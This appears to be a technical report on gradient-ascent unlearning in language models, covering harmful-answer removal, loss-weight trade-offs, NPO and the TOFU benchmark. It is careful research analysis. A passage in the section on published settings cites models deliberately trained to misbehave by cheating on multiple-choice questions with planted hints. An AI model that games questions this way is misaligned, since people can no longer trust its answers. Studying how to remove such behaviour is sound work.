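Yao and colleagues judge that on normal questions, both forms of unlearning kept the reward and the responses similar to the original model's. The rewards for the two OPT models support this. Plain ascent lowered the reward by 0.24 on OPT-1.3B and raised it by 0.33 on OPT-2.7B, while training on BookCorpus lowered it by about 1.7 and 1.8. But on Llama 2, plain ascent lowered the reward by 0.91, which is hard to call similar because it is about half the drop that BookCorpus training caused in the OPT models.

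With mismatch, the reward on the OPT models rose more than 0.6 above the original. The authors attribute the rise on OPT-1.3B to random variation in sampling, but their own results make this unlikely. When they scored the original models on TruthfulQA questions a second time, for their experiment on false answers, the scores differed by only 0.005 for OPT-1.3B, 0.02 for OPT-2.7B and 0.13 for Llama 2.

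A more likely cause is the mismatch loss. In the code Yao and colleagues released, the random responses come from the answer lists of the whole TruthfulQA file, including answers to questions held out for testing. The loss pairs these responses with harmful prompts, so the model learns to write short statements in the style of TruthfulQA without learning which answer belongs to which question. The reward model may score that style higher, but the answers were not necessarily better. When asked what happens if you go outdoors in cold weather with wet hair, OPT-1.3B after ascent with mismatch replied that it turns into snow and that no rain comes from the earth's surface.

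On Llama 2, similarity fell from −0.42 to −1.32 with the mismatch loss but only to −0.69 with plain ascent, although mismatch did better on reward. Which form did less damage also depended on the measure for OPT-2.7B. In the Llama 2 samples, normal behaviour had changed in that the repeated string from the harmful prompts appeared in two of the six responses to normal questions after each form of ascent.

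The anchor text and the questions for this test both came from TruthfulQA, so any overlap between them matters. The released code randomly divides the questions into 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing, and computes the anchor only on the training part. An evaluation that used only the test part would avoid overlap, but that part would hold about 165 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions, and the evaluation used 200 normal prompts. The researchers must therefore have repeated some questions or taken some from outside the test part. The samples again contain a duplicate, which suggests repetition, but the release includes no evaluation script that would show which they did.

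Even without any overlap, the test covers the same kind of text that the anchor was applied to. It can show whether the anchor failed on such text, but not whether unlearning damaged abilities outside the anchor's scope. Yao and colleagues ran no broad benchmark of knowledge, reading, arithmetic or reasoning, although suitable tests were available and Jang and colleagues had already used some. The results therefore don't show how much general ability the three models lost.

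### Human-feedback training was slower but left readable answers

Yao and colleagues also trained OPT-1.3B on PKU-SafeRLHF with RLHF, mostly at default settings. They fine-tuned it on good responses, trained a reward model on human preferences, then used reinforcement learning to make the language model's responses score higher. On one A100 graphics processor, unlearning took about 2% as long as the full RLHF procedure and roughly as long as ordinary fine-tuning. In another variant of unlearning, they replaced the random responses in the mismatch loss with the fixed sentence "I can't assist it." and adjusted the loss weights again.

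| OPT-1.3B | Harmful, trained prompts | Harmful, unseen prompts | Diversity, trained prompts | Fluency, trained prompts | Reward, normal | Similarity, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on good responses only | 34% | 38% | 0.801 | 2.94 | −2.92 | −0.64 |
| Full RLHF | 4% | 7.5% | 0.868 | 3.41 | −3.21 | −0.83 |
| Ascent + fixed refusal | 1% | 3% | 0.864 | 1.42 | −3.26 | −1.08 |

Yao and colleagues claim better alignment than RLHF in their abstract, but their conference slides call the performance "comparable", which fits the numbers better. On unseen prompts, ascent with mismatch produced 14 harmful responses out of 200 and RLHF produced 15. On prompts used in training, RLHF did better, with 4% harmful responses against 6%. Plain ascent had a lower rate than RLHF on both sets, but in the samples it answered almost every harmful prompt with blank space.

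RLHF also changed ordinary answers less than either form of gradient ascent. Its similarity score was −0.83, close to the original model's −0.78, while plain ascent scored −1.03 and ascent with mismatch −0.94. The measure is rough, since the model fine-tuned on good responses scored −0.64, which makes it appear more similar to the original than the original is to itself. RLHF scored worst on fluency, probably because it wrote new text that the original model could not easily predict.

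The authors point out that the comparison favours RLHF, which had good responses to learn from. But they also chose loss weights for unlearning separately for each model, while leaving RLHF mostly at its default settings. The time saved by unlearning is too large for these differences to explain, although it covers a single run and not the search for weights that work. The saving helps a developer who only needs to stop harmful answers quickly, but it is of little use to one who also wants sensible replies, unless the gibberish can be avoided.

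The fixed-refusal variant matched the harmful rates of plain ascent, 1% and 3%, and gave the model a readable sentence to output. Yao and colleagues see no significant difference overall between fixed refusals and random responses, but for users a refusal is much better than blank space or a remark about the solar system. The variant's diversity score of 0.864 is weak evidence of quality, because a sentence of four different words scores 1 even if the model repeats it in every response. On OPT-1.3B, the variant had the lowest similarity score on normal questions of the three forms of unlearning. Refusals of ordinary questions could explain this. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that risk, but they did not count such refusals, and they tested the variant only on this model.

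### Copyrighted text and false answers

The method gave similar results on two other tasks. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned the three models on the first Harry Potter novel, unlearned part of it, and prompted them with passages from the rest. The share of continuations that resembled the book fell from 20% on OPT-1.3B, 70% on OPT-2.7B and 81% on Llama 2 to 1% or less, with a diversity of only 0.007. In the preprint's copyright samples, OPT-1.3B after plain ascent filled its responses with the word "Harry" instead of continuing the novel. To reduce false answers, Yao and colleagues applied ascent to wrong answers from HaluEval, a set of misleading questions. On unseen questions from the same set, the share of responses clearly closer to the wrong answer than to the right one fell from 45.5–60% to 8.5–12.5%. Diversity never exceeded 0.14, so the models had mostly stopped giving readable answers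 to such questions, true or false.

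## How loss weights and learning rate set the trade-off

In most of the 2023 runs, the models stopped producing readable text as well as harmful answers. How much else a model loses depends partly on the loss weights, the learning rate and the number of steps, which the developer sets before training. Yao and colleagues publish the values they used for each model but give no rule for choosing them.

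### Where the anchor balances ascent

A short calculation shows how the forget loss and a KL anchor balance near the original model. This is the report's own approximation, not a result from the paper, and it initially leaves out the mismatch loss.

Take a single direction in which the parameters can move, and let δ be the distance from the original model along it. Let g be the rate at which the loss on the harmful responses rises with δ. Let F be the sensitivity of normal outputs, meaning how strongly the model's predictions on the normal data change with δ. (Formally, F is the Fisher information, the average squared rate of change of the log-probabilities.) For small δ,

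rise in forget loss ≈ g δ

KL divergence on normal data ≈ ½ F δ²

The divergence has no term proportional to δ because it is zero at the original model and can never be negative. Its gradient is F δ, which is zero at the start and grows with the drift. One training step with learning rate η is therefore

δ ← δ + η (ε₁ g − ε₃ F δ)

and the movement stops where the two terms in the bracket cancel:

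δ* = (ε₁ / ε₃) · (g / F)

Suppose the ratio of the weights is 0.5 and g is 2. The balance is then at a shift of 0.25 in a direction with F = 4, and at a shift of 100 in a direction with F = 0.01. A shift of 100 is far outside the range where the approximation holds, so it shows only that the anchor will not stop the drift near the original model.

The anchor therefore protects only what the normal data exercise. This is partly what the developer wants. If δ is the change in one token's logit, F equals p(1 − p), where p is the token's original probability. After "Bees make", a word with a probability of 0.7 has an F of 0.21, while "hopeless", at perhaps one in a million, has an F of about one millionth. Ascent can make such a word even less likely there while barely raising the anchor loss. But F is also small for every ability that the normal data do not use. If they contain only short factual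 questions in English, many directions that matter for writing code or French will have a low F. A heavier anchor helps little in those directions, since multiplying ε₃ by five only lowers the balance from 100 to 20. Adding code or French to the normal data raises F in those directions.

By the same formula, at the balance point with F = 4, the forget loss has risen by 0.5 and the KL divergence is 0.125. Halving the ratio of the weights halves the rise in forget loss but cuts the KL divergence to a quarter, so each equal increase in forget loss adds more KL divergence than the one before.

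In a real run, g changes during training. In the earlier three-token example, the push on the unwanted token grew from 0.40 to 0.93 in three steps, and such growth moves the balance point outwards. With a bounded loss, the push fades as the response becomes unlikely, which moves the balance point back in. The mismatch loss changes the numerator to ε₁ g − ε₂ r, where r is how fast the loss on the random responses rises in the same direction. If ascent is damaging the model's grammar, r is positive and the mismatch loss reduces the shift.

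### What the learning rate and the number of steps add

The learning rate determines how quickly and smoothly the model approaches δ*, although it does not appear in the formula for that point. The table tracks the two example directions with ε₁ = 0.5, ε₃ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.01.

| Steps | Shift where F = 4 | Shift where F = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 9.5 |
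| 10,000 | 0.25 | 63 |

In the well-protected direction, the model reaches the balance within 100 steps and further training changes nothing. In the other direction, the anchor has had little effect after 1,000 steps. The shift is 9.5, compared with 10.0 without any anchor, and its only limit is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. A developer therefore cannot train for as long as unlearning takes and rely on the anchor to limit the damage.

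A learning rate that is too high causes overshoot. With F = 4 and a learning rate of 0.4, the first step goes to 0.4, past the balance at 0.25, and the second comes back to 0.16. If the learning rate is above 0.5, each swing is larger than the one before. This limit is 2 / (ε₃ F), where ε₃ is the anchor weight, so under plain gradient descent a heavier anchor needs a lower learning rate. Raising the anchor weight from 1 to 5 would lower the limit from 0.5 to 0.1.

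Small batches add noise because each one gives a different estimate of the gradient. Yao and colleagues used one or two harmful answers per batch. With batches this small, the parameters fluctuate around the balance point instead of settling on it, and they fluctuate more when the learning rate is high. The final model then depends partly on which examples came last. Lowering the learning rate towards zero during the run reduces this effect.

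### Why the ratio matters more than the absolute weights

The calculation so far assumed plain gradient descent. Developers usually train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW, which adjust the step for each parameter. Sweeney (2026), in *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars*, writes out the AdamW update. Without weight decay, which also shrinks each parameter slightly at every step, it is

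θ ← θ − η · m̂ / (√v̂ + c)

Here m̂ is a running average of the parameter's gradient, v̂ is a running average of the squared gradient, and c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying all the loss weights by ten, for example from 0.5 and 1 to 5 and 10, multiplies both m̂ and √v̂ by ten, so the step hardly changes and the run is almost the same. Under plain gradient descent, it would have the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by ten.

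The KL anchor has no gradient on the first step, so without a mismatch loss the total gradient is ε₁ times the forget gradient. Adam's normalisation cancels the factor ε₁, so runs with ε₁ at 0.5 and at 0.05 take practically the same first step, in which nearly every parameter moves by about η. A smaller ε₁ lets the anchor's gradient counter the forget gradient sooner, but only a lower learning rate makes the first steps smaller.

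Whether the code sums or averages the loss over tokens also changes the ratio. Suppose the harmful answers have 200 tokens each and the normal answers 10, with a weight of 0.5 on the forget loss and 1 on the anchor loss. If both losses are averages per token, the ratio is 0.5. If both are sums, the forget loss counts 200 tokens for every 10 in the anchor loss, and the effective ratio is 10. The 2023 code averages the forget loss, but the equations sum it, so a developer who implements the equations with the published weights may get much stronger ascent than the original experiments used.

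### Published settings, and what they do to the mismatch comparison

The table lists the settings that Yao and colleagues used for harmful answers, along with those from two later papers. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, applied ascent to models they had deliberately trained to misbehave, and their row gives the values for models that cheat on multiple-choice questions. Sweeney used ascent to remove memorised secrets, with separate loss weights for keeping the model's skills and its refusals.

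| Run | Forget weight | Mismatch weight | Anchor weight | Learning rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues, OPT-1.3B | 0.5 | none | 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 batches of 2 |
| The same, with mismatch | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 batches of 2 |
| Yao and colleagues, OPT-2.7B | 0.1 | none | 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 batches of 1 |
| The same, with mismatch | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 batches of 1 |
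| Yao and colleagues, Llama 2 7B (LoRA) | 0.05 | none | 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,000 batches of 2 |
| The same, with mismatch | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,000 batches of 2 |
| He and colleagues | 1 | none | 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁶, falling | 3 passes over 500 pairs, batches of 16 |
| Sweeney, default | 1 | none | 0.3 (skills), 0.5 (refusals) | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 pass |

Without the mismatch loss, the ratio of forget weight to anchor weight in the 2023 runs ranged from 0.05 to 0.5. He and colleagues chose a ratio of 0.2, which is within that range, but their anchor is ordinary cross-entropy on questions without a planted hint, so its gradient can be nonzero at the start. Their run used 1,500 harmful examples, about as many as the 2023 runs, but split them into only about 94 batches, which were larger and less noisy. These values did not suit every model. The 20-billion-parameter model still cheated often, and the 4-billion-parameter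 model could hardly answer questions that contained a hint.

The three pairs of 2023 runs on harmful answers don't isolate the effect of the mismatch loss, because each pair also changed another setting. On OPT-1.3B, the run with the mismatch loss used a learning rate ten times lower. The forget weight was 20 times higher on OPT-2.7B and 40 times higher on Llama 2, perhaps because the mismatch loss, at weight 1, would have dominated the update with a forget weight of 0.1 or 0.05.

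The benefit claimed for the mismatch loss is in doubt because the results also track the learning rate and forget weight. OPT-1.3B was the only model whose text stayed varied with the mismatch loss, and also the only one trained with a lower learning rate and no increase in forget weight. The large drop in Llama 2's similarity to the original model may likewise come from the 40-fold forget weight. Separating the effects on OPT-1.3B would require running plain ascent at the lower learning rate.

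The paper's experiment on copyrighted text contains one clean comparison. Both Llama 2 runs used a forget weight of 0.1, an anchor weight of 1 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, and the only listed difference was the mismatch loss. The results were similar. The text was equally repetitive in both runs. With the mismatch loss, the reward on ordinary text was slightly worse (−4.83 against −4.66) and the similarity to the original model slightly better (−0.37 against −0.44). The comparison covers only one model and 100 prompts of each kind, but it provides no evidence that the mismatch loss by itself prevents gibberish.

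The settings also weaken the comparison with fine-tuning on BookCorpus. That baseline ran for 2,000 batches, twice as many as unlearning, and on OPT-2.7B its learning rate was ten times as high. Some of the harm that seemed to come from the choice of training text may instead come from more and larger training steps.

### Six weightings that all damaged refusals

Changing the loss weights does not always fix a failed run. Sweeney trained small models first on a general skill, then on 64 random codes paired with project names, and finally to refuse prompts about those projects. He then tried to remove the codes while keeping the refusals. He wanted the result to match a second model that had received the same skill and refusal training but had never seen the codes.

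To measure refusal, he took the log-probability of a refusing reply minus that of a complying one, which he calls the margin, and placed it on a scale between two reference models:

closure = (margin after unlearning − margin before) / (margin of the target − margin before)

A closure of 1 matches the target, 0 means no change, and a negative value means refusals are weaker than before unlearning.

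Gradient ascent made the codes harder to extract but severely weakened the refusals. With six combinations of the three loss weights, all at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ for one pass, closure ranged from −15 to −33 on a 0.5-billion-parameter model and from −33 to −55 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Five runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model with the default weights averaged −43.4, even though those weights included 0.5 for the refusal loss. A single run on a 9-billion-parameter model gave −38.7. When the secrets were records resembling personal profiles instead of random codes, the average on the 1.5-billion-parameter model was −146.8. Negative preference optimization (NPO), a bounded loss, still weakened the refusals in that model, but its average closure was only −1.33.

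The scale exaggerates the damage if the two reference models refuse almost equally strongly. For example, if their margins differed by 0.1, a closure of −40 would mean that the margin fell by 4, though even that would divide the odds of refusing by about 55.

Sweeney explains the direction of the effect with a calculation much like the one for the anchor. For a step of size α in direction d, the loss on refusals, L_S, changes by approximately

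α ∇L_S · d + ½ α² dᵀ(∇²L_S) d

Refusal training has already made the first term small. The second term depends on the curvature of the loss. If the curvature along d is positive, the damage grows with the square of the distance moved. As he notes, this explains the direction of the change but not its size.

The experiment tested six weightings, all at the same learning rate and run length. None of them protected the refusals, though a lower learning rate or a shorter run might have. The text to forget was also a set of secrets rather than harmful answers. But the refusals concerned the same projects as the secrets, much as a model's refusals of dangerous requests concern the same subjects as a forget set of harmful answers to such requests. A developer who applies ascent to a model that already refuses some requests should therefore test those refusals separately.

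### Restricting updates to selected weights

Loss weights apply to the whole model at once. Another way to limit the damage is to choose which of the model's own parameters may change. Anjarlekar and Pombra (2026), in *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection*, give each parameter a score before training starts:

score = |G_f| / (|G_r| + ε)

G_f is the gradient of the loss on the forget set, and G_r is the gradient of the loss on the normal data. The constant ε is the 5th percentile of the sizes of G_r, which keeps the score from becoming extremely large when G_r is close to zero. The method selects the parameters with the highest scores and adds a little random noise to them, because a model that has already learned both data sets has small gradients, which slows unlearning. It then trains only those parameters, using whatever unlearning loss the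 developer prefers. In tests that selected 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the parameters, the best share depended on the task.

The score resembles the ratio g/F from the balance formula, but G_r is a poor measure of sensitivity because gradients of opposite sign cancel when averaged. Suppose two normal texts give one parameter gradients of +3 and −3, and another parameter gradients of +0.1 and +0.1. The averages are 0 and 0.1, so the first parameter looks safer to change. The average squares are 9 and 0.01, so normal outputs depend far more on the first parameter. The score also requires ordinary cross-entropy on the normal data, because the gradient of a KL anchor is zero in the original model.

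Anjarlekar and Pombra tested the method on harmful prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, using two 7-billion-parameter models. For normal data, they used general web text and prompts with harmless responses, a broader choice than TruthfulQA alone. They measured toxicity on held-out prompts and a second data set, and usefulness on four question-answering benchmarks. The harmful-prompt results are in a supplement, and the main paper gives figures for two other tasks. In the first, a model unlearns facts about invented authors by learning to decline questions about them. In the second, a model is trained with NPO to unlearn knowledge useful for cyberattacks. The table gives the share of facts the first model still recalled and the share of multiple-choice questions the second answered correctly.

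| | Authors to forget | Authors to keep | Cyberattack questions | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.8% | 95.6% | 45.0% | 58.5% |
| All weights | 2.7% | 87.0% | 28.2% | 57.1% |
| All weights, with noise | 1.7% | 88.5% | 27.5% | 57.4% |
| Random selection | 2.7% | 86.6% | 34.0% | 58.0% |
| Selection by score | 1.6% | 93.3% | 28.0% | 57.0% |
| Selection by score, with noise | 1.5% | 93.3% | 26.0% | 57.7% |

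On the invented authors, training only the weights selected by score preserved about six percentage points more of the facts to keep than training all the weights. Random selection gave no such gain, so the score carries useful information. The gain did not extend to facts further from the normal data. The full method scored 88.0% on real authors and 87.0% on general world facts, slightly below the 90.1% and 88.1% from training all the weights. This fits the weakness of the anchor, since both the anchor and the score rely on the normal data to determine what to protect.

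On cyberattack knowledge, selection without noise was no better than training everything, and the full method improved each figure by about two points or less. The paper gives no error margins for these differences. Neither set of figures comes from gradient ascent, so they are only indirect evidence that selection would prevent the damage ascent does. Computing the scores added little time, taking about 7% as long as the ten unlearning passes that followed.

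### Choosing weights and a stopping point

The loss on the forget set is a poor guide to when to stop training, so that decision has to be made from text the model generates. The procedure below is a suggestion based on the experiments above.

1. Set aside test prompts that none of the losses will use. They should include harmful prompts from a different source than the forget set, ordinary questions, harmless questions about dangerous subjects, and tasks that the normal data do not cover, such as arithmetic or code. If the model already refuses some requests, include those too. Record the original model's answers to all of them.

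2. Decide how much ordinary performance the model may lose. Sweeney chose among versions of his own editing method with a rule of this kind. A version had to keep its skill score at 0.90 or more and prefer refusing on at least 99% of the refusal prompts, and the secret had to be nearly impossible to pick out from decoys. Among the versions that passed, he took the one with the strongest refusals.

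3. Average every loss per token and set the anchor weight to 1. A forget weight of 0.1 is a reasonable start, because the 2023 runs without mismatch used 0.05 to 0.5. Begin with a learning rate below the one that suits ordinary fine-tuning of the same model, and use the same kind of training, since adapters usually need a higher rate than full models.

4. Save the model often. He and colleagues did so every 20 steps. From each saved version, generate answers to a few hundred of the test prompts, and count harmful answers, blank or repetitive answers, and refusals of ordinary questions separately.

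5. Change one setting at a time. If the quality of answers swings from one saved version to the next, lower the learning rate or enlarge the batches. If ordinary answers deteriorate before harmful ones become rare, lower the forget weight. If only the tasks outside the normal data suffer, add examples of those tasks to the normal data before trying a heavier anchor.

6. Stop at the first version that meets the target for harmful answers and stays within the permitted losses. Training further to reach the lowest possible harmful rate adds drift in the directions that the anchor does not protect. Then test the chosen version on fresh prompts, because picking the best of many versions favours one that was lucky on the first set. Even if none of 200 fresh answers is harmful, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

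## Why gradient ascent collapses, and the bounded loss proposed in its place

A low learning rate and a heavy anchor can delay the damage from gradient ascent, but the forget loss keeps changing the model for as long as training lasts. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, tracked gradient ascent until the model broke down, and proposed NPO, a loss that changes the model less and less as training continues. Their experiments test forgetting facts rather than stopping harmful behaviour, so a good score is weak evidence of how a model will answer a dangerous request.

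### The TOFU benchmark and its two scores

The facts come from TOFU (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built around 200 invented authors. GPT-4 wrote 20 question-and-answer pairs about each. Since the authors do not exist, a model can know about them only from these 4,000 pairs. Researchers first train a model on all the pairs, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data). A second copy, trained only on the pairs about the other authors, shows how the model would behave if it had forgotten perfectly. Maini and colleagues found that none of the methods they tried unlearned effectively. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for language-model unlearning.

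The score for forgetting starts from the truth ratio. For each question, TOFU has a reworded correct answer and five wrong answers in the same sentence pattern, and

truth ratio = mean of p(wrong answer)^(1/length) / p(correct answer)^(1/length)

where the length is in tokens, so that long answers do not score lower merely for being long. A model that knows the author gives a ratio well below 1. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the ratios from the unlearned model with those from the retrained one, over all the questions to forget. The p-value of this test is the forget quality. A low value means that the two models are clearly different, and Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

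That threshold is much easier to reach when the forget set is small. With the 40 questions of the 1% task, the two models' cumulative distributions can be 0.30 apart at their widest point and still pass. With 300 questions, the most that Zhang and colleagues used, the limit is about 0.11.

Model utility measures usefulness as the harmonic mean of nine scores. The probability of the correct answer, the overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer, and the truth ratio are each measured on the authors to keep, on real authors and on general facts about the world. A utility near zero can mean that a single ability has failed, because one very low score pulls the harmonic mean down sharply. For example, if eight scores were 0.7 and one was 0.01, the utility would be 0.08.

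### What happened as training continued

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on the forget set for ten passes and averaged the results of five runs. They tested gradient ascent alone, with ordinary cross-entropy on the normal data, and with a KL anchor.

With ascent alone, utility soon fell to zero. Forget quality rose briefly and then fell too, while the model's predictions moved rapidly away from the original's and its answers turned into gibberish. Zhang and colleagues call this catastrophic collapse. The cross-entropy anchor did not prevent it. On the 1% task, ascent reached its best forget quality at the sixth update, with or without the anchor, and then deteriorated sharply. On the 5% and 10% tasks, forget quality stayed below 0.05 and then dropped to a tiny fraction of that. A developer would have to stop at the right moment, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in when it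 came.

The retrained model has not been trained on any text about the author, so it gives the correct answer and the wrong ones broadly similar probabilities. Ascent first moves the original model towards this state, but further ascent makes forgetting worse because the correct answer becomes far less likely than it would be by chance. Someone who compared the two models could then tell which one had been through unlearning.

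Other groups saw similar damage. Cha and colleagues combined ascent with training on the normal data in models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and reported a significant loss of utility on TOFU. Replacing ascent with the inverted hinge forget loss largely avoided this. Lai and Chen (2025), in *NEKO at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, used a KL anchor on a model of 1 billion parameters. The model forgot the target data, but they struggled to keep it useful.

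Zhang and colleagues weighted the forget loss and the anchor loss equally in their anchored runs, whereas Yao and colleagues gave the forget loss less weight in their runs without the mismatch loss. A lighter forget weight would probably have delayed the collapse on TOFU, but the loss would still have been unbounded.

### Why ascent has no natural stopping point

According to Zhang and colleagues, the collapse happens because the push does not fade as a token becomes improbable, as seen in the three-token example. Every further step can therefore move the output by about the same amount.

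An anchor cannot fully compensate for this, because the forget loss has no lower bound. Training can always reduce the sum of the two losses by making the harmful or forgotten text even less likely, as long as the anchor loss rises by less than the forget loss falls.

### Deriving NPO from preference optimization

NPO gets that limit from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for training a model on pairs of responses of which people preferred one. Write r for the probability of a response under the current model divided by its probability under the original model. With r₊ for the preferred response and r₋ for the rejected one, the DPO loss is

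L_DPO = − (1/b) log σ(b log r₊ − b log r₋)

where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ) and b is a positive constant. The loss falls when the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one.

A forget set contains only rejected responses. Zhang and colleagues therefore drop the term with r₊ and double the rest, which gives

L_NPO = − (2/b) log σ(− b log r) = (2/b) log(1 + rᵇ)

The original model's probability is a fixed number, so the gradient of log r is the gradient of log p, where p is the response's current probability. Differentiating the loss gives

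∇L_NPO = [2rᵇ / (1 + rᵇ)] · ∇ log p

Gradient ascent minimises log p, whose gradient is ∇ log p without the bracket. NPO therefore moves each response in the same direction as ascent and only changes the size of the step. The doubling makes the bracket equal to 1 at the start, when r = 1.

| Factor on the ascent gradient | r = 1 | r = 0.01 | r = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.01 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
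| b = 0.1 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| b = 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.0000000002 |

As b approaches zero, rᵇ approaches 1 for any fixed r, so the factor approaches 1 and NPO becomes plain gradient ascent. With a large b, the factor falls close to zero after a modest fall in probability, which almost stops the ascent.

Because r is the ratio for the whole response, it reaches 10⁻¹⁰ in a 50-token answer when each token falls to 63% of its original probability. The same fall in a 5-token answer gives r = 0.1, for which the factor at b = 0.1 is still 0.89. NPO therefore slows down earlier on long answers than on short ones.

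The loss is never negative. It starts at (2/b) log 2, which is 13.9 for b = 0.1, and approaches zero as the probability of the response falls toward zero. If the anchor has weight 1 and training lowers the total loss, the anchor loss cannot exceed 13.9. This limit is loose and covers only damage that shows up on the normal data, but gradient ascent has no such limit.

### The theorem on how fast the two losses diverge

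Zhang and colleagues prove how much the fading push slows the drift in a simple case, a logistic regression with two labels. They assume that

- there are no more forget examples than input features, and the inputs are linearly independent;
- the inputs are nearly orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two is at most a constant divided by the number of examples n;
- the lengths of the inputs and of the initial parameter vector lie within fixed bounds;
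- training uses plain gradient descent on the forget loss alone, with a learning rate η of at most 1 in the case of NPO.

Let D(t) be the distance between the parameters after t steps and the initial ones, measured in a norm that weights each direction by the forget inputs. Then, up to constants c that differ between the lines and between the upper and lower bounds,

ascent: D(t) ≈ c · η t / √n

NPO: D(t) ≈ c · √n · log(1 + c′ η t / n)

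The distance grows linearly under ascent and logarithmically under NPO, which is why the paper calls NPO's divergence exponentially slower.

Near-orthogonality lets each example evolve almost independently of the others, so the effect is easy to reproduce for a single response. Suppose each step of ascent lowers the response's log-probability by 0.1, and each step of NPO lowers it by 0.1 times the factor above.

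| Steps | Fall under ascent | Fall under NPO, b = 0.1 | Fall under NPO, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 7.9 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 29 | 5.3 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 53 | 7.6 |

Like gradient ascent, NPO keeps making the response less likely for as long as training continues. At b = 0.1 it behaves much like ascent for the first hundred steps, and by the end it has made the response e⁵³ times less likely, far beyond any practical need. But a developer who stops late loses much less with NPO than with ascent.

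The theorem leaves out most of what makes collapse a problem in language models. Its norm equals the change in the classifier's logits on the forget examples, so it measures no damage elsewhere. A language model uses mostly the same parameters for different prompts, and their inputs are far from orthogonal. The optimiser also differs. AdamW, which Zhang and colleagues used on TOFU, normalises the gradient, so if NPO's factor shrinks for all responses together and there is no anchor, AdamW cancels much of the shrinkage. With an anchor, the factor still matters because it shrinks the forget gradient relative to the anchor's.

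A small experiment by the same group fills part of this gap. They trained a classifier on 200 artificial examples to forget and 1,000 to keep, and measured its KL divergence from a retrained classifier on both sets. Ascent came close to the retrained classifier on the forget set within 1,200 steps. It then drifted away without limit on the examples to keep, even with an anchor. Anchored NPO drifted slowly and levelled off, although its learning rate was ten times higher.

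### What NPO achieved on TOFU

All three forms of NPO (alone and with each anchor) reached nearly perfect forget quality on the 1% task, where some of the older methods also passed the 0.05 threshold. On the 5% task, only the NPO methods passed. On the 10% task, NPO with cross-entropy on the normal data was the only method that passed while keeping most of the model's utility. Its forget quality levelled off after several epochs instead of peaking and falling.

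These comparisons use each method's results from the pass where its forget quality was highest. This favours gradient ascent, whose forget quality peaked only briefly. A developer could not choose the pass this way, because finding it requires the retrained model that unlearning is meant to replace.

Raising the anchor's weight from 0 to 2 on the 10% task improved utility, as expected, but unexpectedly improved forget quality too. Between 2 and 5, forget quality fell again. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the anchor preserves the sentence patterns of the answers while NPO removes the facts, so the model gives a well-formed answer with the wrong name in it, much as the retrained model does. If this is right, the benefit is specific to factual forgetting, because a well-formed alternative to a harmful answer may also be harmful.

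Anchored NPO was again the only method to pass when the forget set grew to 20% and 30% of the authors. At 50%, its forget quality was about 0.001 with the default weights. Raising the anchor weight to 5 brought forget quality above 0.05, with utility above 0.55. At 90%, a weight of 12 met both thresholds. For comparison, a Llama 2 7B model trained on all the authors has a utility of about 0.62.

Forgetting half of TOFU is the paper's most striking result, but two details qualify it. The researchers tuned the anchor weight for NPO but kept equal weights for the ascent baselines. They also measured forget quality on questions about only 20 of the 100 authors the model was supposed to forget, because only those 20, from the 10% task, had the necessary wrong answers.

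### Mixing safe responses into ascent

A second way to soften ascent keeps its unbounded loss and adds safe text to each update. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (Pang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) borrows label smoothing from classifiers, where it replaces a target such as (1, 0, 0), which puts full confidence in one label, with a softer one such as (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). *Label Smoothing Improves Machine Unlearning* combines an inverse form of label smoothing with unlearning on several kinds of data.

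Pang and colleagues treat the text to forget and K − 1 safe texts as if they were K labels. Plain ascent gives them the weights (−1, 0, 0, …), where a negative weight means unlearning. A smoothing rate r, unrelated to the ratio in NPO, changes these to

text to forget: − (1 − r(K − 1)/K)

each safe text: − r/K

With three safe texts and r = −0.8, the weights are −1.6 for the text to forget and +0.2 for each safe text. The model learns the safe texts but also unlearns the text to forget more strongly than before. The paper's loss function gives the safe texts the opposite sign, so it is unclear which of the reported settings trained the model towards them.

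For TOFU, the safe texts were the most similar questions and answers about authors to keep, or "I don't know" if none was similar enough. On the 1% task, plain ascent had not collapsed in the first place. Its utility on Llama 2 7B was 0.599, compared with 0.624 before unlearning. The best of nine smoothing rates gave these changes in forget quality:

- On OPT-2.7B, it rose from 0.054 to 0.405, while utility fell slightly from 0.485 to 0.475.
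- On Phi-1.5B, it rose from 0.054 to 0.097. With only 40 questions, these are neighbouring values of the test, so the gain is the smallest it can register.
- On Llama 2 7B, it stayed at 0.007. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the safe responses instead, it reached 0.266, but the same change made Phi-1.5B worse than plain ascent.

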